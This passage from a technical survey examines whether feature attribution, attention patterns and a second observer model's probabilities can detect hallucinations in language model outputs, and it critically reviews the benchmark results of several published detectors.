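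Curvature does not always solve the problem. Pramanik and colleagues use the function log(1 + exp(z)), which is nearly flat for very negative z. At z = −5, its slope is 0.0067 and its curvature is 0.0066. If z rises from −5 to 5, the function rises by 5.0. The slope alone predicts an increase of 0.07, and adding the curvature term raises the prediction to 0.40. HETA's masking term is better suited to such cases because it measures an actual change in the output.

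In the main test, each prompt combined a story passage with a science passage that answered the question. Two GPT models labeled the words in the science passage that support the answer, and a good method should give most of its attribution to those words. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four models, and integrated gradients scored between −0.41 and −0.28. The published definition of the score is the science passage's share of the attribution minus the story's share. All shares add up to 1, so a method that assigns no negative attribution could not score above 1. The reported figures must therefore use another scale, and only the ranking is informative.

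HETA also did best in the soft removal tests. On one dataset with the model GPT-J, it scored 10.3 for comprehensiveness, compared with 1.87 for integrated gradients. But Pramanik and colleagues used the older form of these tests, which does not control for how much text each method keeps. They also left input-times-gradient out of their main comparisons, which therefore don't show how much HETA would improve on it.

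Ye and colleagues chose tasks in which they knew which part of the prompt the model had to use. Each prompt contained at least ten worked examples of a hidden rule. All but one were compatible with two rules, and the other showed which rule was correct. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number of letters, but turning "vvv" into "vvvvv" can only mean adding two. A faithful attribution method should give the decisive example a high score.

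Removing examples was the best way to identify the decisive one, as expected in a task that can't be solved without it. Among the gradient methods, the simple gradient norm often beat integrated gradients, so a more elaborate method isn't necessarily more faithful. No method was reliable across all the tasks and all six models, and gradient methods generally did worse on larger models. Some methods often failed even when the model only had to look up a value stated in the prompt. Ye and colleagues excluded every question that a model answered incorrectly, so we can learn little from their results about how well attribution explains errors.

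## Do attribution patterns reveal hallucinations?

A detector can use attributions even when they are imperfect explanations, as long as they look different for wrong answers than for right ones. Researchers have proposed two such differences.

One assumption is that a hallucinated token depends little on the relevant input. For example, a model summarizing a document should depend less on it when inventing a date than when copying one. *Embedding and Gradient Say Wrong* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds a detector on this assumption.

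The other is that the attribution for a hallucinated token is spread widely across the input. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* illustrates this with two questions to the model Falcon-40B. Asked which Mediterranean island the resort town of Sliema is on, the model correctly answered Malta, and most of the attribution went to "town" and "island". Asked which Scottish hero became guardian of Scotland in 1297, it answered Robert the Bruce instead of William Wallace, and the attribution spread over the whole question. Even for the correct answer, the attribution didn't single out "Sliema", the word that identifies the island.

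These predictions are separate because a token can draw little on a document without drawing on it diffusely. For example, only 2% of its attribution might go to the document, but all of that to a single word. Neither pattern measures truth. Under both hypotheses, the "Oliver Trump" answer would count as sound because it depended strongly on one statement in the prompt, even though that statement was false.

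### Attribution entropy

The usual measure of diffuseness is attribution entropy, which applies the formula for token entropy to shares of attribution instead of probabilities. Let a_i be the absolute value of the attribution for input token i. The token's share of the total is s_i = a_i / Σ_j a_j.

Suppose four prompt tokens have attribution shares of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy of these shares is 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.150 + 0.150 = 0.87 nats. Equal shares would give log 4, or 1.39 nats.

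The maximum entropy for n tokens is log n, so longer prompts allow higher values. Attribution spread evenly over 100 tokens has an entropy of 4.61. A detector that compares prompts of different lengths should divide the entropy by log n, or it will partly measure length. The normalized entropy in the four-token example is 0.87 / 1.39, or 0.63.

Normalizing has a drawback too, because it makes the score depend on prompt length. If four tokens in a 100-token prompt share all the attribution equally, the normalized entropy is 0.30. In a four-token prompt it would be 1, although the answer depends on four tokens in both cases. Attribution entropy also can't test the first hypothesis by itself, because converting scores to shares discards the total amount of influence.

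A wrong answer can easily have lower entropy than the right one. In the toy model of the previous section, the attributions for "Sydney" were 0.3, 0.1 and 1.6, which give an entropy of 0.61, while those for "Canberra" were 1.3, 0.1 and 1.6, which give 0.81. A detector that flags high entropy would flag the right answer first. These numbers are invented, but they show that the diffuseness hypothesis needs evidence.

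### Early tests in translation and question answering

Some of the first evidence came from machine translation, where the source sentence should determine nearly every word of the output. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* examined a Romanian-to-English model trained on noisy data. People had rated its translations from 0 to 100, and the study treated 567 translations rated below 25 as hallucinated and 3,134 rated above 85 as correct. Many failures were extreme. The model turned a sentence about a journalist founding a periodical into one about a European directive, and another into "B6 - B6 - B6".

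The study used integrated gradients to attribute each output token to the Romanian source and to the English words already written. Source attribution entropy averaged 3.91 for hallucinated translations and 3.51 for correct ones, with standard deviations of about 0.5. If both groups followed a bell curve, that difference would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.71. Entropy over the English words was also higher for hallucinated translations (2.47 compared with 1.73), but it varied more.

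The study reports no correction for sentence length, so the difference may arise partly because the model failed more often on long sentences. If the entropies are in nats, 3.51 corresponds to an even spread over 33 tokens and 3.91 to one over 50.

A classifier trained on these entropies, and on how quickly the attributions changed from one output token to the next, reached an F1 of 0.61 at identifying hallucinated tokens. However, the study had labels only for whole sentences and copied each label to every token in the sentence, so even the word "the" counted as hallucinated in a bad translation. The F1 score is therefore weak evidence about whether the classifier could locate an error within a sentence.

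The study then continued training the model with and without a penalty on source attribution entropy, and compared the results using BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. The penalty raised BLEU from 10.7 to 24.5 on the sentences the model had originally translated worst, and from 35.3 to 44.9 on those it had translated best. The penalty evidently improved translation in general, so this experiment doesn't establish that diffuse attribution caused the hallucinations.

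*On Early Detection*, first released in 2023, compared attribution with uncertainty. It tested six models of 7 to 40 billion parameters on trivia questions and on questions about capitals, company founders and birthplaces. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer, a rule that matched human judgment in 98 of 100 cases. For each model and dataset, the researchers trained four classifiers, each on a different signal from the first generated token. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six models.

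| Signal | TriviaQA | Capitals, founders and birthplaces | Range over all 24 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.34–0.68 |
| Softmax probabilities | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.59–0.72 |
| Attention scores, last layer | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.61–0.81 |
| Activations, last layer | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64–0.80 |

Attribution did worst by far of the four signals. Its entropy was slightly higher for hallucinated answers on TriviaQA, as the hypothesis predicts, but lower on average on the other three datasets. A classifier combining all four signals averaged 0.62 over 15 tests with the larger models, compared with 0.74 for activations alone. The paper notes that the combined network was harder to train, so this result doesn't prove that attribution adds nothing.

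The experiment may underestimate how well attribution detects hallucinations. In nearly all the responses, the first token was a line break, so the integrated gradients explained why the model started a new line, not why it chose a particular name. This affects the other three signals less, because the activations at that position can already contain information about the coming answer. The researchers also tried signals from later tokens and saw no meaningful improvement, but those experiments were only preliminary. Some of the AUROCs for attribution are also suspiciously low. With about 2,000 test questions, random variation can't explain a score of 0.34, so the attribution classifier may not have trained properly.

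### Comparing an answer with and without its question

The detector by Hu and colleagues, called EGH, tests the first hypothesis by removing the whole question. It runs a finished answer through a model twice, once after the question and once alone. If the answer depends on the question, the model's probabilities for the answer's tokens should differ between the runs. EGH measures this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

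D = Σ_i KL(P(A_i | question) ‖ P(A_i | no question))

where A_i is the i-th position in the answer. On 1,000 examples from each task of HaluEval, a benchmark of answers written by ChatGPT, the mean divergence was 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ for hallucinated answers and 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ for the others. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the two groups overlap a great deal. A simple classifier that used this divergence and a related measure, cross-entropy, was right on only 68% of question-answering examples and 63% of summaries.

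EGH therefore uses richer features. It takes the difference between the final hidden states in the two runs, adds the gradient of D, averages the result over the answer and passes it to a small trained network. With Llama 2 7B as the observer model, EGH's accuracy was 97.2% on question answering, 95.1% on summaries and 77.1% on dialogue.

The theoretical argument for these features has a gap. The paper derives them from a first-order Taylor expansion of D around the input without the question. At that point the two runs are identical, so D is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. The useful gradient must come from comparing two different runs, which isn't the gradient in the expansion.

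The gradient also adds little accuracy. On dialogue, hidden-state differences alone were 76.5% accurate, gradients alone 74.2%, and the best combination 77.4%. EGH is thus mainly a probe on hidden states. Its gradients don't assign a score to each word of the question, so they aren't input attributions.

HaluEval is also an easy benchmark in some respects. For three of its four tasks, ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers on purpose. SAPLMA, a probe that reads hidden states without comparing two runs, reached 95.3% on one of these, question answering. The fourth task uses 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses, of which 815 contain hallucinations. EGH scored 83.0% on it, while a detector that never flagged anything would score 83.7%. Hu and colleagues point out that errors in this task tend to conflict with facts about the world, which a measure of dependence on the question isn't designed to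 catch.

### Tracing answers to retrieved documents

The first hypothesis makes more sense when the prompt contains a document that should determine the answer. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for this setting that splits each output token's probability among seven sources.

Every layer of a language model adds to the hidden state twice, first through attention and then through a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately and is thought to supply stored knowledge. TPA converts the hidden state to token probabilities before and after each addition, as if the model ended there. The change in the output token's probability is that component's contribution. For example, suppose a one-layer model gives "Sydney" these probabilities:

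| Point in the calculation | Probability of "Sydney" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Initial embedding | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After attention | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| After the feed-forward block | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| After the final rescaling step | 0.48 | −0.03 |

The contributions add up to the final probability, 0.48. TPA then divides the attention contribution among the question, the retrieved text, the earlier part of the answer and the current token. If these receive 25%, 60%, 10% and 5% of the attention, their contributions are 0.05, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01. These four sources, plus the embedding, the feed-forward blocks and the rescaling step, make seven in total.

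Real layers have many attention heads, which compute attention in parallel. TPA divides a layer's contribution among its heads in proportion to exp(Δz), where Δz is the amount the head adds to the token's logit. Each head's weight is always positive, so a head that lowered the token's logit can still get credit for raising its probability. The seven parts always add up correctly, but they would under any division of the attention contribution, so the exact sum is not evidence that TPA's division is faithful.

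A low contribution from the document is normal for a word like "of" but suspicious for a name. TPA therefore averages each source's contribution separately for each of 18 parts of speech, which gives 126 features per answer. It then trains an ensemble of decision-tree classifiers on these features. The table shows AUROCs on RAGTruth, the corpus of answers written from retrieved documents.

| Detector | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
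|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.591 | 0.591 | 0.702 |
| Probe for semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.809 | 0.700 |
| ReDeEP, copying heads compared with feed-forward blocks | 0.746 | 0.824 | 0.729 |
| NoVo, size of attention-head outputs | 0.761 | 0.851 | 0.826 |
| TPA | 0.787 | 0.868 | 0.821 |

TPA also scored 0.910 on answers by a Mistral model and 0.824 on answers by Qwen3 8B. Its lead over entropy is large, but the entropy figures need checking. The results for entropy, perplexity and another uncertainty score are identical to four decimal places for the two Llama 2 models, which suggests a copying error.

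A more basic problem is that TPA's seven sources add up to the token's probability, so its classifier also receives the uncertainty signal. Lu and colleagues present this as a strength, since a low probability is itself a warning sign. But they didn't train the same classifier on the average token probability for each part of speech, which would have shown how much the split into sources adds. They also removed one source at a time, but this gives only indirect evidence. Removing the final rescaling step lowered F1 by 5.8 percentage points on Llama 3 8B, while removing some other sources slightly improved the results on some models.

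The most informative features partly support the first hypothesis. In the Llama 2 models, hallucination was more likely when the retrieved text contributed little to nouns. In Llama 3 8B, the most informative feature was the retrieved text's contribution to prepositions. A large contribution from the rescaling step to numbers indicated a hallucination in Llama 2 7B but a correct answer in Llama 2 13B. A fixed rule about where attribution should go would therefore fail on some models.

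Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, trace dependence between passages. Their method, SIRG, uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output score backward through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer by fixed rules. SIRG then proceeds as follows:

1. It splits the document into sentences and the answer into lines, and keeps only content words such as nouns, verbs and names.
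2. For each fragment of the answer, it averages the attributions of the content words. The score of an earlier fragment is the highest score among its own content words.
3. It links each answer fragment to the earlier fragments with the highest scores. These can come from the document or from the answer itself.
4. A small language model, already trained to judge whether two texts agree, reads the linked fragments and decides whether the answer fragment is hallucinated.
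5. SIRG flags the whole answer if the share of hallucinated fragments exceeds a threshold.

In the paper's examples, hallucinated fragments depend more on the model's earlier output and less on the document. According to the paper, this happens because the model treats a phrase that should convey information from the document as one that only links other phrases. SIRG discards function words first because they normally depend on the words just before them.

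SIRG achieved an F1 of 76.6% on RAGTruth answers by Llama 7B and 81.8% on those by Llama 13B. LRP4RAG, an older method that pools relevance scores over all tokens, achieved 73.5% and 75.9%. These scores may not be comparable, because the paper seems to score some methods on correct answers and others on hallucinated ones. In discussing SIRG's threshold, it calculates precision and recall for correct answers. But it reports a precision of 43% and a recall of 89% for SelfCheckGPT on the Llama 13B answers, of which 590 are correct and 399 hallucinated, and those figures are possible only for the hallucinated answers. Labeling every Llama 13B answer correct would already give an F1 of 75% for correct answers.

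Attribution also has a limited role in SIRG, since the final classifier reads only the selected text, not the attribution scores. SIRG worked best with 15 linked fragments and less well with only one or two. The experiments didn't compare attribution with a simpler way of choosing fragments, such as similar wording, so the classifier's ability to compare texts may account for much of the result.

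### Using attribution to choose which tokens to inspect

Attribution can also direct a detector to the parts of an answer that matter. In *LAFaCT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) first train a simple classifier on the hidden state of an answer's last token to predict whether the answer is correct. They then attribute the classifier's output, rather than a next-token score, to the answer's tokens. Their preferred attribution method, DeepLIFT, compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, here a sequence of padding tokens.

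LAFaCT converts the attributions to shares of their total and keeps the highest-scoring tokens until they account for 80% of it. A recurrent network processes the hidden states of these tokens in order and summarizes them as a vector. LAFaCT compares this vector with those of answers known to be correct or hallucinated, and assigns the new answer to the class with the closer examples.

An ablation varied only how the detector chose tokens. The AUROCs in the table are averages over two Llama models and two datasets, TruthfulQA and the GSM8K math problems.

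| How the detector chose tokens | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.825 |
| Last token only | 0.835 |
| Token entropy | 0.830 |
| Log-probability | 0.834 |
| Importance to the meaning | 0.852 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.871 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.877 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.883 |

Choosing tokens by entropy was hardly better than using them all, while choosing them by attribution raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.05 over entropy. The comparison somewhat favors attribution, because the attributions come from a classifier trained on correctness labels and so contain information about which tokens help predict errors. Entropy and log-probability are calculated without that training. The experiment shows that attribution can find useful hidden states, but not that attributing an ordinary next-token score would do the same.

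The hypotheses at the start of this section concern the prompt's influence, yet LAFaCT works best when it excludes prompt tokens from its selection. Including them lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.05, and the paper concludes that they add noise.

With Llama 2 7B, LAFaCT averaged 0.863 on five question-answering datasets, compared with 0.832 for MIND, the next best detector. When the researchers tested LAFaCT on each dataset after training it on the others, its average fell to 0.737. That was still higher than the 0.695 averaged by the best method that needs no training, but most of LAFaCT's advantage disappeared on unfamiliar data.

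### Does attribution add anything to uncertainty?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *RePPL*, because they score the same answers by uncertainty, by attribution and by both together. They start from a third hypothesis, that the prompt's influence is unstable when a model hallucinates. Their attributions are attention weights averaged over all heads and layers, which require less computation than gradients.

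RePPL samples ten answers to a question and records how much attention each prompt token receives in each answer. For every prompt token, it divides the standard deviation of these values by their mean to get a ratio r. With the recommended settings, InnerPPL is the average of log(1 + r) over the prompt tokens. If a token receives 8%, 10% and 12% of the attention in three samples, r is 0.16 and log(1 + r) is 0.15. If it receives 2%, 10% and 18%, r is 0.65 and log(1 + r) is 0.50.

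A second score, OuterPPL, measures uncertainty as the summed negative log-probability of the model's most probable answer, divided by the average length of the sampled answers. RePPL adds a small constant to InnerPPL and multiplies the result by OuterPPL. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5 7B. CoQA and SQuAD include a passage to read, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions, as used here, do not.

| Score | CoQA | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
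|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.749 | 0.755 | 0.836 | 0.768 |
| OuterPPL (uncertainty) | 0.782 | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.777 |
| InnerPPL (attention variability) | 0.832 | 0.753 | 0.801 | 0.763 |
| RePPL (both) | 0.835 | 0.781 | 0.846 | 0.800 |
| EigenScore | 0.830 | 0.773 | 0.825 | 0.795 |

Adding attention variability to the uncertainty score raised the AUROC on all four datasets, by 0.005 to 0.053. The largest gain was on CoQA, where attention variability did almost as well alone as it did combined with the uncertainty score.

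Part of this gain may come from sampling rather than attribution. When a model writes ten different answers, its attention to the prompt will probably vary because the answers vary. InnerPPL could then be an indirect measure of disagreement between answers, which EigenScore measures directly from hidden states. EigenScore also uses ten samples, and RePPL beat it by only 0.005 to 0.021. Combining EigenScore with OuterPPL would show whether attention adds anything beyond disagreement, but Huang and colleagues don't report that test.

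The evidence that attribution helps independently of uncertainty is therefore modest. RePPL shows a small gain that sampling might explain, LAFaCT shows a larger gain that depends on labels, and the early question-answering study shows no gain. TPA's comparisons can't separate the effects of attribution and uncertainty because its features include the token's probability.

### Attention as a cheaper substitute

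Several of these methods use attention instead of gradients because a model computes attention weights anyway. But attention measures influence less directly than a faithful attribution would. An attention weight shows how much of a token's information a head takes in at one position, not how that information affects the output. Later layers may not use it, or it may lower the chosen token's score.

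Attention can still be useful for detection. In *On Early Detection*, a classifier trained on attention scores averaged 0.71 over all 24 tests, compared with 0.65 for softmax probabilities and 0.48 for integrated gradients. Of RePPL's three ways of combining attention across layers, the plain average did best. It outperformed rollout, which multiplies attention through successive layers to trace indirect influence.

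Detectors based on attention and those based on sampling may suit different errors. If an answer contradicts a passage in the prompt, the model may have attended to the wrong part of the prompt, and it could repeat the mistake in every sample. The model's guesses may vary more when it lacks the knowledge to answer, but then the prompt contains no relevant passage to attend to. RePPL's experiments allow a rough check because they include both AttnScore, which uses attention, and semantic entropy, which uses sampling. The table gives average AUROCs for the two datasets with passages and the two without.

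| Model | Detector | With a passage | Without a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | AttnScore | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AttnScore | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Semantic entropy | 0.65 | 0.73 |

In the smaller model, attention does better than sampling when there is a passage and worse when there isn't, as expected. In the larger model, semantic entropy does better than attention in both cases, and attention does worse with a passage than without one. Semantic entropy doesn't always do better without a passage either, since it averaged 0.71 in both settings on Llama 3.1 8B.

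This check is crude because a wrong answer to a question that comes with a passage doesn't necessarily contradict the passage. The model may have added an unsupported detail or failed to find the relevant sentence. A better test would label each error as a contradiction or a gap in knowledge and compare the detectors on each kind. Still, the reversal between two models of the same family suggests that the type of task alone isn't enough to choose a detector.

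## Can a second model's signals stand in for those of the model that wrote the text?

Forced decoding works with any open model, so a researcher can compute probabilities, entropies and attributions for an answer using both the model that generated it and an observer model that did not. If the prompt and settings match the original run, the generating model's values reflect how it produced the answer. The observer's values show how probable the same words are under that second model, and which parts of the prompt raise or lower that probability.

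Using a second model's signals is different from moving a trained detector between models. When Goldshtein and colleagues transferred GURI, for example, it still used the probabilities of whichever model had written the answers.

### One wrong answer under four models

The table returns to the earlier confident error, in which a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", and adds three imaginary observers that process the finished answer.

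| Model | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Negative log-probability of "Sydney" | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating model | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Observer with the right fact | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| Observer with the same misconception | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Observer without the fact | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

The observer with the right fact exposes an error that the generating model's own probabilities don't reveal. The observer with the same misconception can't expose it, because "Sydney" is a likely answer under both models. The observer without the fact can't either, because it assigns the correct answer an even lower probability than "Sydney".

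The observer with the right fact has low entropy, so a detector that used only its entropy would miss the error. The observer without the fact has high entropy whichever city the text names. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, warn about this problem when they discuss using an open model's entropy as a proxy for a closed model's. The proxy's entropy measures its own uncertainty about the text, and they expect bias if the two models differ in knowledge, style or architecture. They don't test how large the bias is.

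An identity shows what an observer's token probabilities add. Let p_g be the generating model's probabilities at one position and p_o the observer's. The observer's negative log-probability, averaged over the tokens that the generating model might draw, is

−Σ_i p_g(i) log p_o(i) = H(p_g) + KL(p_g ‖ p_o)

The first term on the right is the generating model's entropy, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the two models disagree. The entropy is 0.13 nats for both observers. Disagreement adds 2.77 nats for the observer with the right fact, for a total of 2.91, but only 0.04 for the observer with the same misconception, for a total of 0.17. When the generating model is confident, its entropy is low, so almost all of a large score must come from disagreement.

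Attributions also change meaning when they come from a second model. If self-attribution is faithful, it shows which prompt words led the generating model to "Sydney". Cross-model attribution shows which words make "Sydney" more or less likely under the observer, and these need not be the words that caused the error. Attributions of a log-probability also contain the factor 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.03 for the generating model and 0.95 for the observer with the right fact, so the observer's attributions would be about 32 times larger, other things being equal. A detector that used their size could therefore succeed by measuring disagreement between the models, which the observer's token probability already measures.

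### How well an observer's probabilities find errors

No published study appears to have compared self-attribution with cross-model attribution using the same detector on the same labeled text. Gorbett and Jana (2026) made a direct comparison for uncertainty in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. They had open models with up to 8 billion parameters answer questions, always taking the most probable token, and then ran each answer through a second model. They computed the answer's perplexity and mean token entropy under both models.

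The tests were MMLU's multiple-choice questions, TriviaQA (with and without a passage to read) and GSM8K's mathematics problems. On MMLU, the observer's perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.607 for the generating model's perplexity and 0.595 for its entropy. On GSM8K, the same three scores were 0.623, 0.533 and 0.584. On TriviaQA without a passage, the generating model's entropy did best, at 0.779, compared with 0.750 for the observer's perplexity.

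Averages conceal how much depends on the choice of observer. The table gives AUROCs for some of the pairs.

| Test | Generating model | Observer | Generating model's entropy | Generating model's perplexity | Observer's entropy | Observer's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | OLMo 7B | Qwen 7B | 0.503 | 0.599 | 0.697 | 0.896 |
| TriviaQA, no passage | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | 0.840 | 0.851 | 0.814 | 0.938 |
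| TriviaQA, no passage | Llama 1B | Qwen 7B | 0.840 | 0.851 | 0.806 | 0.738 |
| TriviaQA, passage | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | 0.859 | 0.885 | 0.922 | 0.825 |
| GSM8K | Llama 1B | Qwen 7B | 0.559 | 0.531 | 0.659 | 0.652 |

The second and third rows cover the same answers from the same small Llama model. That model's own perplexity gave an AUROC of 0.851. Using the larger Llama's perplexity instead raised the AUROC to 0.938, while using Qwen's lowered it to 0.738. The larger Llama answers more of these questions correctly than Qwen does (67% versus 59%), which probably explains part of the difference.

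Gorbett and Jana propose that an observer from a different family helps because it makes different confident errors. On MMLU, the AUROC of the observer's perplexity was unrelated to how much more accurate the observer was, and pairs of similar size from different families did best. On TriviaQA with a passage, more accurate observers did help. Pairs with a large accuracy gap averaged an AUROC of 0.78, and pairs with a small gap averaged 0.59. But every observer was at least as accurate as the model it checked. Even the OLMo and Qwen models, which are the same size, differed by about 15 percentage points on MMLU. The experiments therefore don't show that a different but equally accurate model is enough, and they didn't test a weaker one.

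To see which errors the observer catches, Gorbett and Jana sorted answers by whether each model was right. In one TriviaQA pair, the observer's mean perplexity was 18 times higher when only the generating model was wrong than in the other cases, while the generating model's entropy was 1.6 times higher. We would expect this pattern from the Sydney example. But the factor of 18 overstates how well the signal separates individual answers, because perplexity is an exponential, so a few very improbable tokens can dominate its mean. Even when both models were right, the mean was 97. Some of those answers may have had high perplexity because the observer would have worded them differently, a weakness of the method that the researchers acknowledge.

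Gorbett and Jana's explanation for the observer's worst result is less convincing. When Qwen checked Mistral's TriviaQA answers, its perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, and they suggest that the two models had the same gaps in knowledge. But Mistral's own perplexity, which doesn't involve Qwen, scored 0.30 on those answers, while Mistral's entropy scored 0.847. Something about the answers themselves, such as their format, probably distorted both perplexity scores.

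In the same results, the observer's mean entropy on TriviaQA was about as useful for detecting errors as the generating model's, which partly eases the concern about using a proxy's entropy. With a passage, the observer scored 0.743 and the generating model 0.732; without one, they scored 0.738 and 0.779. Both entropies tend to rise on hard questions, where errors are more common, even though the observer's entropy is not an estimate of the generating model's.

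### Reading an answer or answering the question

Gorbett and Jana also asked the observer whether the answer was correct. In a separate method, they had the observer answer the question itself and checked whether the two answers matched. The table gives mean AUROCs for pairs in which the observer was more than five percentage points more accurate than the model that wrote the answer.

| Signal | Extra computation | MMLU | TriviaQA, passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
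|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer's perplexity | one pass | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Observer's entropy | one pass | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Observer's probability of "Yes" when asked if the answer is correct | one pass | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Match with the observer's own answer | one answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy of the generating model | ten answers | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

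Having the observer write its own answer worked at least slightly better than either of its token scores on every test. The gap was very large in mathematics. Qwen solved 90% of the GSM8K problems itself, but its perplexity on the small Llama's solutions had an AUROC of only 0.652.

Forced decoding is a likely cause, because the observer computes each token's probability from all the text before it, including the generating model's mistakes. Suppose a solution states that 7 × 8 is 54. The observer may give "54" a low probability, but it will give normal probabilities to the later steps that correctly use 54, and to the final answer. Averaging over the whole solution then obscures the one improbable token. When the observer writes its own solution instead, the generating model's mistake is not part of its input.

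Processing an existing answer takes less compute than writing a new one, which matters if a service wants to pass only doubtful questions to a stronger model. Gorbett and Jana measured how much of the accuracy gap between the generating model and the stronger one such a service would recover, averaged over every possible share of questions passed on. Ranking answers by the observer's perplexity scored 0.803 on MMLU and 0.628 on GSM8K, compared with 0.546 and 0.583 for the generating model's entropy. Under their formula, random choice scores 0.5 rather than the 0 they state, because passing on a random 30% of the questions recovers 30% of the gap, and the average over all shares is one half. Against that baseline, the MMLU result is still strong, but the GSM8K result is modest.

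*HalluEntity*, by Yeh and colleagues, used a second model's token scores on finished answers a year before Gorbett and Jana, who believe they were the first to do so. The scores in *HalluEntity* were only slightly better than guessing. The biographies in that study contain many improbable words that are correct, whereas a short answer can be wrong in only a few places.

### Vicuna's attributions for ChatGPT's answers

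The case study in *Usable XAI* comes closest to a test of cross-model attribution. Its premise is that a model may follow the command in a prompt but neglect the subject. Asked for a story about "King Renoit", an invented name, a model might retell *The Three Musketeers* and claim it is about him. The researchers wanted to see whether the way attribution was divided between kinds of words in the prompt could reveal such errors in ChatGPT's answers. They had no access to ChatGPT's gradients, so they calculated the attributions with Vicuna-7B as the observer.

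They chose 632 answers from a benchmark in which people had checked the individual claims, keeping only answers whose claims were almost all right or almost all wrong. The detector then worked as follows:

1. It runs each question and answer through Vicuna and computes input-times-gradient for every pair of question word and answer word.
2. For each answer word, it rescales the scores so that the highest is 10, and sets low scores to zero.
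3. It gives each question word one score, the sum of its attributions divided by their p-norm (the p-th root of the sum of their p-th powers).
4. It averages these scores over each part of speech in the question, which produces 82 numbers per answer.
5. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, learns from 80% of the answers to predict hallucination from the 82 numbers.

The third step mostly measures how many answer words a question word influenced. With p = 5, the value used in a companion experiment, a question word that influenced 32 answer words equally would score 16, and one that influenced only one answer word would score 1, however strong the influence. Lu and colleagues later also averaged their attributions by part of speech, but over the answer words.

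The next table gives the published scores in percent. The last row and the last column are calculations from those scores.

| Detector | Model used | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 88.4 | 50.3 | 64.1 | 50.6 | 50 |
| FacTool | GPT-4 | 95.3 | 72.9 | 82.6 | 73.0 | 27 |
| Vectara | DeBERTa | 90.3 | 60.5 | 72.4 | 59.5 | 50 |
| Attribution | Vicuna-7B | 90.2 | 74.2 | 81.4 | 70.2 | 62 |
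| Attribution | Mistral-7B | 88.7 | 75.0 | 81.3 | 69.6 | 73 |
| Flag every answer | none | 88.4 | 100 | 93.8 | 88.4 | 100 |

*Usable XAI* calls the attribution detector competitive with FacTool, which is true by F1. But the random detector's precision, which equals the share of hallucinated answers, implies that about 88% of the test answers were hallucinated. Labeling every answer as hallucinated would therefore beat every detector in the table on both F1 and accuracy.

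The detector's F1 is only about one point below FacTool's, but it raised many more false alarms. With Vicuna as the observer, it flagged 74% of the hallucinated answers and 62% of the sound ones. With Mistral, it flagged 75% and 73%, so it barely distinguished them. FacTool flagged 73% and 27%. These rates are rough because the test set had about 126 answers, of which only about 15 were sound.

Even the small advantage with Vicuna might not come from attribution. A question without any proper nouns presumably gets a zero for that part of speech, so the 82 numbers also reflect which parts of speech the question contains. The researchers did not test a classifier that used only the parts of speech, or one that used Vicuna's token probabilities. Without ChatGPT's gradients, they also could not test whether ChatGPT's own attributions would have done better.

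The companion experiment in *Usable XAI* computed attributions with Vicuna on 950 reading questions, and Vicuna seems to have written the answers too. The researchers used the attributions to select the most influential sentences of each passage, then gave these and the answer to a small text classifier that predicted whether the answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.715, compared with 0.634 when it received the whole passage and 0.731 when it received sentences that people had selected. Attribution was clearly useful for finding evidence here. Repeating the experiment with a different model's attributions for the same answers would be one way to test whether a second model's signals work as well.

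### An observer's hidden states and attention

Observers do better when a detector is trained on their hidden states. The probe in *A Single Direction of Truth* looks for sentences that a source document does not support. An observer, usually from Google's Gemma 2 family, processes the document followed by the text being checked. A logistic regression then uses the hidden state at the final full stop to predict whether the last sentence is hallucinated. The probe needs one forward pass through the observer and no information about which model wrote the text.

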